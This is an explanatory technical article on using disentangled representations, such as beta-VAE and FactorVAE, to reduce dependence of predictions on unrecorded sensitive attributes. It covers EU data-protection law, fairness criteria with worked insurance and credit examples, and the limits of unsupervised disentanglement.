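# Using disentangled representations to limit the effect of unobserved sensitive variables on fair prediction

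## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Fair machine learning is the study of predictive models that treat groups of people differently. Most of its methods require data on which group each person belongs to. A smaller line of research covers what developers can do when nobody recorded this information. One approach is to use an encoder to rewrite each observation so that each underlying characteristic is represented separately. The predictor can then ignore the sensitive one.

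Car insurance in Europe illustrates the difficulty. *Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2021) points out that insurers there cannot ask potential clients about origin or religion. They do hold each client's address, first name, occupation and type of car. Suppose that 80 of every 100 drivers from an ethnic minority live in the north of a city, compared with 10 of every 100 other drivers. If a model trained on past claims, without data on ethnic origin, adds €100 to every premium in the north, minority drivers pay an average of €80 extra and other drivers pay an average of €10 extra.

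Leaving the sensitive column out, or never having had one, is called "fairness through unawareness". Grari and colleagues judge it clearly insufficient. In their example, the colour and model of a car, together with the driver's occupation, can introduce a gender bias into the price. A proxy is a recorded quantity that carries information about an unrecorded sensitive variable. The insurer could delete the district as well, but the first name, the occupation and the car would remain, and several weak proxies can together be as informative as one strong one. Most of them also carry legitimate information about risk, so deleting them all would leave little to predict with. Photographs and pages of text have no column to delete. An insurer without the sensitive column also cannot check whether its prices differ between ethnic groups.

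The sensitive variable, s, is the characteristic that predictions should not depend on. The target variable, y, is what the predictor learns to predict, and ŷ is its prediction.

### Why sensitive variables go unrecorded

Legal and privacy restrictions account for many of the gaps in data on sensitive attributes. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models, adds missing metadata as another cause and warns that an attribute can still be inferred when it is not recorded. It cites experiments in which language models inferred people's demographic traits from stereotypical cues in a conversation, and those inferences affected the models' answers, although the people had not disclosed the traits.

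Some people also decline to answer voluntary questions about religion or sexual orientation. Those who skip them may differ from those who answer, so conclusions drawn from a partly complete column can be wrong.

Other gaps come from the way developers build data sets. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, the study that first tested the proposal described below, observe that labels of any kind may be scarce in very large collections. Someone who gathers a million images for general use does not yet know what other people will predict from them, and so cannot know which characteristics will turn out to be sensitive. Some characteristics never occur to anyone. For example, a speech system might work badly for people with a stammer, but no one would have thought to record who stammers. Locatello and colleagues suggest that a suitable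 code might protect even against biases its makers are unaware of, which is the most ambitious hope for the idea and the hardest to check.

### The law in the European Union in late 2026

Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so Article 9 does not explain why a dataset might lack them. Article 9(2) allows exceptions, including for reasons of substantial public interest.

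The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, builds on that exception. Its original Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems (roughly, their developers) process such data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, which also covers deployers (organisations that use a system) and AI systems and models outside the high-risk category. The new article permits these added groups to process the data but does not require them to. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, education, credit scoring and life insurance among the high-risk uses. Motor insurance is not one of them, so the car insurer would have to rely on the extended permission.

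The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for the purpose. The organisation must restrict re-use of the data, pseudonymise them, control and document access, and prevent other parties from accessing them. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

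Two of these conditions affect the technical problem. The deletion requirement means that a developer may have s while training a model but not afterwards. The necessity test makes permission to process s depend on what current methods can do. If a developer could correct a bias well enough without s, processing s to correct it would no longer be justified. Using s to detect the bias might still be justified, since someone would need to verify that a correction made without s had worked.

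The main obligations for high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, the permission in Article 4a should apply earlier, so that providers can prepare.

Article 9 of the GDPR may also change, but it had not by late 2026. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position would allow the use of sensitive data in training AI models, with new safeguards. Negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position. On 17 November, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still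 described the GDPR changes as planned.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

We need a measure of dependence to say that a prediction depends on s. Let y = 1 mean that a driver makes no claim in a set period, and let ŷ = 1 mean that the insurer predicts this and offers the cheap tariff. The counts below are invented.

| Group | Drivers without a claim | Of these, offered the cheap tariff | Drivers with a claim | Of these, offered the cheap tariff |
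|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 drivers) | 80 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| B (100 drivers) | 60 | 45 | 40 | 10 |

Demographic parity requires the rate of positive predictions to be the same in every group:

P(ŷ = 1 | s = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = B)

In group A the insurer offers the cheap tariff to 60 + 5 = 65 drivers out of 100, and in group B to 45 + 10 = 55. The demographic parity gap is the difference between these two rates, here 10 percentage points, and a gap of zero means parity. Some researchers, including Grari and colleagues, instead report the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one, here 55/65, or about 85%. With this measure, parity corresponds to 100%.

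Equalized odds compares error rates. Among people with the same true outcome, the predictor must give a positive answer equally often in each group:

P(ŷ = 1 | s = A, y) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = B, y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Among drivers without a claim, 60 of 80 in group A and 45 of 60 in group B get the cheap tariff, which is 75% in both groups. Among drivers with a claim, 5 of 20 in group A and 10 of 40 in group B get it, which is 25% in both. The insurer's decisions therefore satisfy equalized odds exactly, but they miss demographic parity by 10 points, because 65% of all drivers in group A get the cheap tariff compared with 55% in group B.

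The remaining difference comes from the base-rate gap, the difference between groups in how often the target is truly positive. Here the base rates are 80% in group A and 60% in group B. To reach parity, the insurer would have to offer the cheap tariff to ten more drivers in group B. Even if it picked only drivers who will not make a claim, it would then offer the tariff to 55 of the 60 such drivers in group B, or 92%, against 75% in group A, so equalized odds would fail. Whenever base rates differ, a predictor can satisfy both parity and equalized odds only if its predictions carry no information about y. Someone has to choose between the two on moral or legal grounds, because the data cannot show which is right.

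A predictor can fail both requirements. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) gives an illustrative classifier for the Adult data set, a standard test case in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifier predicts a high salary for 40% of women and 70% of men, a demographic parity gap of 30 points. It also correctly identifies only 50% of the women who earn that much, compared with 86% of the men. Making these last two rates equal would satisfy a weaker requirement called equal opportunity, which places no condition on false positives.

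Locatello and colleagues use demographic parity as their standard and assume that y and s are independent. The base-rate gap is then zero and the two requirements no longer conflict, which makes the problem simpler than it usually is in insurance or hiring.

### Codes, factors and disentanglement

Each image in a computer-generated collection might show a single object on a plain background, with only the object's shape, colour and position varying between images. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, but the object's shape, colour, and horizontal and vertical position determine all of them. The quantities that together produce an observation, such as shape and colour in this example, are called its factors of variation.

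An encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that turns an observation x into a much shorter vector of perhaps ten numbers. This vector is the code, also called a representation and often written r(x). A downstream predictor is a model that someone later trains on the finished code to predict a target variable. One code can serve many such predictors: one team may want to predict the shape of the object, another its position. Reusing the code saves work, but it also means that the maker of the code may not know which factor will be the sensitive one.

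The way a code arranges the factors matters, as well as whether it contains them. For example, colour c might range from 0 (blue) to 1 (red), and horizontal position p from 0 (left) to 1 (right). A code made up of c + p and c − p retains all the information about both factors, since the sum of the two numbers is 2c and their difference is 2p. But the code is entangled because each number mixes colour with position. If a predictor meant to predict whether the object is on the right relies mainly on the first number, it will predict "right" too often for red objects. The code (c, p) holds the same information, but a predictor trained on it can read position from the second number without using colour.

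A disentangled code is one in which each factor of variation has its own dimension, or its own block of dimensions, so that a change in one factor changes only that part of the code. Locatello and colleagues set the idea within a simple model of where data come from. Independent factors z₁, …, zₖ each take a value, and an unknown mixing process then turns them into the observation:

p(x, z) = p(x | z) · p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(zₖ)

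The encoder's task is to undo the mixing. This task is at least well posed for generated images, because a program chose the shape and colour separately. It is less clear what the separate factors behind a driver's insurance record would be, or whether ethnic origin and place of residence would be two of them and independent of each other.

The usual starting point for learning such codes is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013. It consists of two neural networks that learn together. For each observation the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every dimension of the code, which define a small bell-shaped cloud of possible codes. The procedure draws one code z at random from that cloud, and the second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the observation from it. Training maximises

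E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where the expectation runs over codes drawn from the cloud. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's cloud q(z | x) departs from a fixed prior distribution p(z), typically a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The two pull against each other: a precise code helps the decoder but costs more under the penalty, so the encoder has a reason to drop whatever does not help to rebuild the observation. All of this needs only the observations themselves, with no labels for s, y or any other factor. Nothing in the formula refers to separate factors, however, and a VAE can reconstruct its images well from a thoroughly entangled code.

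### The proposal and the three cases

The proposed approach trains an encoder to represent each factor of variation, including the sensitive one, in a separate part of the code. A downstream predictor can then learn y from the relevant parts without using the sensitive part, or a developer can remove the sensitive part before passing the code to the predictor.

Removing the sensitive part requires identifying it first, which takes some information about s, whereas a predictor can leave that part unused without anyone knowing which part it is. Which option is open to a developer therefore depends on what information was recorded.

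In the hardest case, nobody recorded s at any stage. The developer can still learn a code and train a predictor on it, but has no labels to locate the sensitive part of the code and cannot compute either fairness measure, since both formulas include s. The developer can only choose a code that makes fair predictions more likely and rely on evidence from other data. Locatello and colleagues address this situation, and their examples include general-purpose codes for large image collections. They withhold s while training the encoder and the predictor, and use it only to score the result.

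Sometimes a developer has s only during training. Volunteers may have supplied it, or the developer may hold it temporarily under Article 4a. The developer can use these labels to find which part of the code varies with s, remove that part, and measure the effect. Once in use, the system has to make predictions for new people from the code alone, without their value of s. Any later check needs fresh labels, because the population may have changed.

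Third, s may be known only through proxies. Shao and colleagues study answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users can write short profiles. The profile text often hints at a user's country or education, and the researchers use it in place of labels to decide what to erase from the model's representation of the answers. This works only to the extent that the profile reveals the same sensitive information that the representation contains. Grari and colleagues instead infer a stand-in for s from the other recorded variables, using an expert's causal diagram. They warn that the stand-in may pick up other information too. If race is also missing from the records, for instance, it can leak into a stand-in meant for gender. In Europe the approach may also create a legal problem, since Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, and a good enough proxy for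 ethnic origin arguably does that.

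## Why predictions can depend on a variable nobody recorded

A predictor can favour one group even if nobody recorded the groups and membership has no statistical connection with the target. Locatello and colleagues explain this with a causal model in which y and s are two of the independent factors that produce an observation x. The encoder learns from x alone, and the downstream predictor learns from pairs consisting of a code r(x) and a value of y. With arrows running from causes to effects, the model looks like this:

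y → x ← s

x → r(x) → ŷ

The target y and the sensitive variable s do not directly affect each other, but s affects x, and the prediction is computed from a code of x. Predictions can therefore vary with s unless the predictor relies only on features of x that s does not affect.

### How an observation links independent variables

Suppose someone throws two dice and reports only the total. The dice are independent, but once we know that the total is 9, a 3 on the first die means a 6 on the second. In the model above, x corresponds to the total. We can learn nothing about y from s alone, but we may learn a good deal about y from s once we know x.

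For example, a phone might estimate whether a room is well lit (y) from the average brightness of a portrait (x). That brightness also depends on the person's skin tone (s), which has no effect on the room's lighting. Among portraits of the same medium brightness, those of people with darker skin come, on average, from better-lit rooms. A predictor that receives only the brightness gives all these portraits the same prediction, so it predicts "badly lit" too often for people with darker skin.

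### A counterexample with one bit of data

Locatello and colleagues' first theorem is that even the best possible predictor can violate demographic parity in this model. "Best possible" means that the predictor's probabilities match the true ones, p(ŷ | x) = p(y | x). Such a predictor can still make mistakes when x leaves y uncertain, because it draws each prediction at random from these probabilities. If 30% of the people with a certain x are truly positive, everyone with that x has a 30% chance of a positive prediction.

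One example is enough to prove the theorem. Let y, s and x each be 0 or 1, and let x = min(y, s), so that x is 1 only when y and s are both 1. Past lending could produce data of this kind. Let y = 1 mean that a person repays debts reliably, s = 1 that the person belongs to a group to which banks used to lend, and x = 1 that the person's credit file shows a repaid loan. Reliable people from the excluded group have no repaid loan on file, and neither do unreliable people from either group. If the groups are equally large and half of each is reliable, there are four equally common types of people:

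| Reliable (y) | Banks lent to the group (s) | Repaid loan on file (x) | Share of people | p(y = 1 given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 1 |

Three of the four types have x = 0, and only one of them is reliable, so p(y = 1 | x = 0) = 1/3. Everyone in the excluded group has x = 0, so that group's rate of positive predictions is 1/3. In the other group, half the people have x = 1 and always get a positive prediction, and the other half get one with probability 1/3, so the rate is 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 2/3. The demographic parity gap is 33 percentage points, even though the two groups are equally reliable.

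Most real systems give a positive answer when the probability reaches a threshold, often 0.5, rather than drawing answers at random. This widens the gap here, as the rate of positive answers is 50% in the group with access to loans and zero in the excluded group. The predictor is right for 75% of people, the highest accuracy possible from x. It also fails equalized odds, since it accepts every reliable person in one group and none in the other.

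The result does not depend on these particular probabilities. Write b for p(y = 1) and q for p(s = 1), both strictly between 0 and 1, and t for p(y = 1 | x = 0). Then

t = b(1 − q) / (1 − bq)

The rate of drawn positive predictions is t when s = 0 and b + (1 − b)t when s = 1. The difference between them is

b(1 − t) = b(1 − b) / (1 − bq)

which is always greater than zero. This proves the theorem. Locatello and colleagues prove it by contradiction, assuming parity and deriving b = 1, but the direct calculation also gives the size of the gap. If banks had excluded only 10% of people instead of half, the gap would be 45 points instead of 33. A file without a repaid loan would then usually belong to an unreliable person, and the few reliable people whom the banks had excluded would get the same low score.

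### What the missing variable would have added

If the predictor could use s, it could draw its answers from p(y | x, s) instead. The rate of positive answers within a group would then be

Σₓ p(y = 1 | x, s) · p(x | s) = p(y = 1 | s) = p(y = 1)

This is the same for both groups because y and s are independent. Without s, the rate is

Σₓ p(y = 1 | x) · p(x | s)

and nothing forces the groups to be equal. The two sums can differ only if p(y | x, s) differs from p(y | x) for some x, in other words if y and s are dependent once x is known. In the credit example, the predictor assigns a probability of 1/3 to everyone without a repaid loan. The true share of reliable people among them is 1/2 in the excluded group and zero in the other.

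Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, compare predictors based on x with the best predictor that also uses the group. A score is calibrated for a group if, among members with a given score, the share with a positive outcome equals that score. They prove that, for common loss functions, a predictor's average departure from calibration is at most a constant times the square root of its extra loss relative to that best predictor.

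When y and s are independent, a score that is calibrated for every group has the same average in every group, so predictions sampled from it satisfy demographic parity. Sampled predictions are therefore close to fair whenever s would add little to their accuracy, although the guarantee is weaker for small groups.

Applying a threshold to predicted probabilities can create a gap between groups even when answers sampled from the same probabilities show none. For example, a dataset might contain computer-generated images of hearts and squares, each turned by a random angle, with y = 1 when the angle is below 90 degrees. An image of a heart shows the angle, but a square looks the same after every quarter turn, so its image leaves four possible angles and p(y = 1 | x) is 1/4. Sampled answers are positive for 25% of both shapes. With a threshold of 0.5, the predictor gives a positive answer for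 25% of hearts and no squares. Recording the shape separately would not have helped, because the image already reveals it.

### The argument for disentangling

Trained predictors also perform worse than the best possible one. Locatello and colleagues point out that the mixing process may be too complicated for a predictor to undo, and that training it to predict y does not specifically encourage it to separate y from s. The model's structure may add further biases.

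A disentangled code might prevent this. Suppose that one part of the code, r_y, depends only on y, and another part, r_s, depends only on s. Then

p(y | r(x)) = p(y | r_y, r_s) = p(y | r_y)

so the best predictor can ignore r_s. Its predictions depend only on r_y, which does not vary with s. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, give a short proof that this is enough for demographic parity: if a code has the same distribution in every group, then so does anything calculated from it, including a decision made with a common threshold. The proof works equally well for the part of a code that a predictor actually uses.

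Locatello and colleagues justify the second equality by noting that y is independent of r_s, but the equality also depends on r_y being free of s. Consider the code (y + s, s). Its second number depends only on s and is independent of y, but the best predictor uses it, because subtracting it from the first number gives y exactly. These predictions are fair. A predictor that ignores the sensitive part is fair only if the rest of the code is free of s. If a developer deleted the second number to protect the group, the predictor would have only y + s, and with both probabilities at 0.5 its drawn answers would be positive for 25% of people with s = 0 and 75% of people with s = 1.

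### What no code can repair

This argument does not apply to the counterexample, where x is a single bit. A predictor is then defined by a₀, the chance of a positive answer when x = 0, and a₁, the chance when x = 1. The positive rate is a₀ in the excluded group and b·a₁ + (1 − b)·a₀ in the other. These are equal only if a₀ = a₁, in which case the prediction does not depend on x. In the credit example, this would lower accuracy from 75% to 50%. An encoder cannot recover separate values of y and s from one bit, and Locatello and colleagues concede in a footnote that disentanglement may not help in such cases. The theorem therefore shows that the problem exists but is not evidence that disentangling solves it.

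There is a more general limit. Call a code lossless if x can be reconstructed from it exactly, so that the encoder is an invertible function. Knowing the code is then the same as knowing x:

p(y | r(x)) = p(y | x)

A lossless code doesn't change the best possible predictor's predictions, so it doesn't change their demographic parity gap either. If the code also fully separates y from s, the best predictor can make the same predictions from r_y alone, so they are fair. Such a code therefore can't exist if the best predictor on the raw observations is unfair.

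Locatello and colleagues suggest that the best predictor on a disentangled code might be fairer than the best predictor on x, but perhaps also less accurate. By the equation above, it can be fairer only if the encoder has lost some information about y. Otherwise, disentangling can help only predictors that have too little data or capacity to be the best possible.

### Predictors with limited capacity

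Encoding data can help a limited predictor even though it adds no information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages. Given unlimited computing power to break the cipher, an encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, but in practice a language model can predict far more from the plain text. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a set of permitted predictors. Processing data can increase the information usable by those predictors.

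The sum-and-difference mixture from the colour and position example shows how this could affect fairness. Let x = (y + s, y − s), with y and s independent and each equal to 0 or 1 with probability 0.5. Half the sum of the two numbers in x is y, so the best predictor makes no mistakes and satisfies parity without any encoder. Locatello (2021) repeats the analysis in the doctoral thesis *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* and writes that y and s "can become" dependent once x is known. In this example they remain independent, because x determines both.

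Now restrict the predictor to comparing one number with one threshold. This is the smallest possible decision tree.

| Rule for a positive prediction | Accuracy | Positive rate when s = 0 | Positive rate when s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y + s is at least 1 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| y + s is at least 2 | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| y − s is at least 0 | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| y − s is at least 1 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
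| y is at least 1 (disentangled code) | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Every informative rule on the mixed numbers produces a gap of 50 points. The four rules are equally accurate but differ in which group they favor, so someone without s would have no reason to prefer any of them. With the disentangled code (y, s), the same kind of predictor is fair and always right. Adding a second comparison would also have solved the problem, because a tree that accepts everyone for whom y + s is at least 2 or y − s is at least 1 recovers y perfectly from the mixed numbers.

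### Predictors with limited data

When training data are scarce, disentanglement brings a similar benefit only for some predictors. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that a linear predictor fitted by maximum likelihood, with no penalty on its weights, makes identical predictions from a disentangled code and from any invertible linear mixture of that code, provided the best fit is unique. Ordinary linear regression is an example. If it gives y a weight of w₁ and s a weight of w₂ when fitted to (y, s), it will give weights of (w₁ + w₂)/2 and (w₁ − w₂)/2 to y + s and y − s, which add up to the same prediction. If s appears to matter by chance in a small sample, the regression makes the same mistake with either code.

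The codes differ once training favours predictors that use few inputs. Predicting y takes one non-zero weight with the disentangled code and two with the mixture, so a limit of one input excludes the correct solution only for the mixture. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two penalised linear regressions, one of which (the lasso) pushes weights to exactly zero. The lasso on the disentangled code predicted best when only 5% of the factors mattered and there were very few training examples. All combinations of code and regression performed similarly once the sample was large. The simulation measured prediction error, not differences between groups, but a predictor that puts less weight on irrelevant factors will also put less weight on s if s is one of them.

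Many neural networks have no such preference. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies learning methods whose predictions stay the same when all the training and test inputs are rotated or reflected in the same way. A standard example is a network with a fully connected input layer and symmetric random starting weights, trained by gradient descent. Apart from scale, (y + s, y − s) is a reflection of (y, s), so such a network gains nothing from having the two factors on separate axes.

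Ghosh and colleagues also show how much worse rotation-invariant methods can perform. They assume n training examples with yes-or-no labels and Gaussian inputs with d dimensions, of which only k affect the probability of a positive label. Any rotation-invariant method then has an extra loss, above that of the best possible predictor, of at least order (d − 1)/n. A simple alternative writes each weight as a product of two numbers and trains both by gradient descent, which reduces the extra loss to order k log d / n. With 100 dimensions and one relevant input, these are 99/n and about 4.6/n, ignoring constants. The choice of predictor can therefore determine whether disentangling has any effect. Locatello and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, which can benefit from separate axes because they split on one dimension at a time.

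### Codes that discard information

A code can also help by leaving information out. From x = (y + s, y − s), an encoder could discard s by keeping only half the sum of the two coordinates, which is y. Every predictor trained on this code would then satisfy demographic parity, however large or badly trained it was, and the code would keep everything useful for predicting y.

The choice is harder when the best evidence about y is mixed with s. Suppose the credit file in the earlier example also includes a questionnaire that classifies 70% of people correctly, with errors unrelated to the group. The most accurate predictor accepts anyone who has a repaid loan or a good questionnaire result. It is right for 77.5% of people, and it accepts 65% of the group with access to loans but only 50% of the excluded group. If the encoder drops the loan record, accuracy falls to 70% and the gap disappears.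 Locatello and colleagues anticipate this exchange of accuracy for fairness. A code can make even the best possible predictor fairer only in this situation.

An encoder without labels has no reason to make this choice, however. A VAE could just as well drop the questionnaire.

### Conditions for the argument to hold

Disentangling can be expected to give fair predictions, without a record of s, under four conditions.

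- The observation must contain evidence about y that can be read without knowing s. A developer can partly check this from accuracy alone. If the groups have the same base rate, the demographic parity gap cannot exceed the sum of their two error rates. An overall error of 1% therefore limits the gap to 2 points for groups of equal size. If one group makes up only 10% of people, all the errors might fall on it, and the limit is 10 points.

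- The variables y and s must be independent. If they are correlated, even a part of the code that contains nothing but y carries information about s.

- The encoder must really separate the factors. A number that follows y closely but shifts a little with s can still cause a large gap if many people are near the threshold. The parts must not share noise either. If the same blur disturbs both r_y and r_s, the best predictor will use r_s to estimate the blur.

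- The predictor must be able to ignore irrelevant parts of the code, and its training must lead it to do so. Most models have the ability, since they can set a weight to zero. Whether they use it depends on the amount of data and on whether the learning method favours solutions with few inputs.

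## Learning a disentangled code without labels

An encoder has to separate the factors before a predictor can use them separately. If s is unobserved, the encoder has to learn to do this from the observations alone. Most methods start from the variational autoencoder and change its penalty.

### The terms of the VAE objective

Recall that the VAE objective is a reconstruction term minus a penalty:

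E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

For images, the reconstruction term is a sum over pixels, so a factor that changes many pixels, such as the position of a large object, counts for more than one that changes only a few.

The penalty is a sum over dimensions. A dimension in which the encoder's cloud has mean μ and variance σ² contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 for every observation adds no penalty and carries no information. If the variance for each observation is instead 0.01, and the means are spread out so that the dimension's overall variance is still 1, the average penalty is 2.3 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Training keeps such a dimension only if it improves the reconstruction by more than that.

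Averaged over the whole data set, the penalty splits into three parts, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, derived:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) · … · q(z_d)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

Here q(z) is the aggregate code, the distribution that results from picking an observation at random and drawing a code from its cloud. The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much a code reveals about the observation it came from. The middle term is the total correlation, which measures how strongly the dimensions depend on each other and is zero only if they are independent. The last term measures how far the distribution of each dimension, taken alone, departs from the prior.

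Only the total correlation measures dependence between dimensions. For two Gaussian dimensions with correlation ρ, it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.51 nats when ρ = 0.8.

### β-VAE: a heavier penalty on everything

The simplest change is to multiply the whole penalty by a number β greater than 1. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) reasoned that a tighter limit on information would push the encoder towards the most efficient code. They expected that if independent factors produced the data, this code would follow those factors.

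They tested this on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. With β = 250, the β-VAE had separate dimensions for head angle, emotion and hair style, whereas an ordinary VAE mixed head angle with emotion, glasses and gender. But another dimension of the β-VAE turned an elderly man into a younger woman. A developer who removed sex from that code would have removed age as well.

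The heavier penalty also applies to the mutual information between the observations and the code, so the code stores less about each observation, and fine detail is lost first. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) shows a β-VAE that encoded the position and size of simple shapes but not their rotation. No downstream predictor could have used that code to recover a target variable that depended on rotation.

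### Penalising total correlation directly

Kim and Mnih's alternative, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary VAE penalty and adds a second one for total correlation alone, with a weight γ:

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − γ · TC(z)

TC(z) = E[log (q(z) / (q(z₁) · … · q(z_d)))]

The expectation in the second line runs over the aggregate code. Computing q(z) exactly would require a pass through the entire data set for every code, so FactorVAE estimates the ratio with a classifier:

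1. The encoder produces a batch of codes, for example 64.
2. The procedure shuffles the values of the first dimension among codes in a batch, then separately shuffles the second dimension, and so on. Each shuffled code now combines values from different observations. Every dimension keeps its own distribution, but the dimensions no longer depend on each other.
3. A classifier learns to tell original codes from shuffled ones. Let D(z) be its estimate of the probability that z is an original.
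4. The average of log [D(z) / (1 − D(z))] over original codes serves as the estimate of total correlation.

The last step works because, for an ideal classifier shown equal numbers of both kinds of sample, D/(1 − D) equals the ratio in the formula. If the dimensions are independent, shuffling doesn't change their joint distribution, so the classifier can do no better than chance and the estimate is log 1 = 0. The classifier underestimated the total correlation throughout training, but the true value still fell.

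β-TCVAE, which Chen and colleagues developed independently, has an equivalent objective but needs no classifier. It estimates q(z) from how probable each code is under the clouds of all the observations in the same batch. This estimate is biased, but it avoids training another network.

Both methods separate factors with less loss of reconstruction quality than β-VAE. Kim and Mnih compared the models at about the same reconstruction error on dSprites, a set of 737,280 images of white hearts, ovals and squares. FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on their disentanglement score, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE. Neither model could reliably capture shape, which Kim and Mnih attribute partly to using continuous dimensions for a factor that has only three values. Recorded sex and ethnic origin also usually consist of a few categories.

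A code can have low total correlation without being disentangled. Total correlation is zero for a code that ignores x and draws every dimension from the prior, and also for a code in which only one dimension carries information about x and the rest are empty.

### DIP-VAE: constraining the covariance

A cheaper constraint applies only to the covariances of the code. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, start from this identity:

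Cov(z) = average covariance within the clouds + Cov(μ(x))

DIP-VAE-I penalises the squared differences between Cov(μ(x)) and the identity matrix, and DIP-VAE-II does the same for Cov(z). DIP-VAE-I makes every dimension vary, so when the code has more dimensions than the data have factors, one factor may be spread over several dimensions. DIP-VAE-II lets unused dimensions consist of noise.

Kumar and colleagues measured what is lost by using each method. Their SAP score measures separation, and it is higher when a single dimension predicts each factor much better than any other dimension does.

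| Method | SAP score, dSprites | Reconstruction error, dSprites | Reconstruction error, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.04 | 0.0017 | 0.0876 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 0.08 | 0.0032 | 0.0937 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 (32 for CelebA) | 0.55 | 0.0113 | 0.1572 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.19 | 0.0018 | 0.0904 |
| DIP-VAE-II, light penalty | 0.22 | 0.0023 | 0.0884 |
| DIP-VAE-II, heavy penalty | 0.53 | 0.0079 | 0.1477 |

DIP-VAE-I can improve separation with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, but the highest scores on dSprites still come with reconstruction errors about five to seven times that of the VAE. At β = 60, the reconstructed shapes were hazy blobs.

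Factors can still be predicted from a code that separates them. In CelebA, a simple classifier predicted the label "male" with 83.9% accuracy from the VAE's code, 80.5% from that of a β-VAE with β = 8, and 85.9% from that of DIP-VAE-I. The β-VAE's heavier penalty made sex harder to predict only because it discarded information in general. Accuracy for wavy hair fell further, from 70.2% to 63.7%.

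A covariance penalty can also miss dependence that total correlation would detect. In the example of colour and position, suppose c and p are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The two numbers in the code (c + p, c − p) then have zero covariance, but they are dependent, because the sum can be close to 2 only if the difference is close to 0. Their total correlation is 0.31 nats.

A further problem is that most of these methods penalise codes drawn from the clouds during training, but downstream predictors normally receive the mean μ(x). Suppose the means of two dimensions each have variance 0.2, with covariance 0.1, and the clouds add variance 0.8 to each dimension. The drawn codes then have a correlation of only 0.1, but the means have a correlation of 0.5. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets for *Challenging Common Assumptions in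 the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. As the penalties grew, the total correlation of the drawn codes generally fell while that of the means rose. DIP-VAE-I was the exception because it constrains the means directly.

### The impossibility theorem

Even a perfectly independent code may be entangled. The same study proves that, for two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that mix every factor with every other and leave their joint distribution unchanged. If one process generates x from z, a second could start from u = f(z), invert f to recover z, and then generate x in the same way. Both processes give x the same distribution, so data on x alone cannot show whether z or u holds the true factors. A code learned only from x must therefore be entangled with respect to at least one of the two.

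A rotation of a two-dimensional Gaussian code is the easiest case to check. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that y = 1 when z₁ is positive and s = 1 when z₂ is positive. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

Each new number has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. They are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance makes them independent. A decoder can compute z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2 and rebuild x as before. The reconstruction is equally good, the code holds the same information, the total correlation is still zero, and the covariance matrix is still the identity. If the encoder's clouds are round, the objectives of β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE therefore have the same value for both codes.

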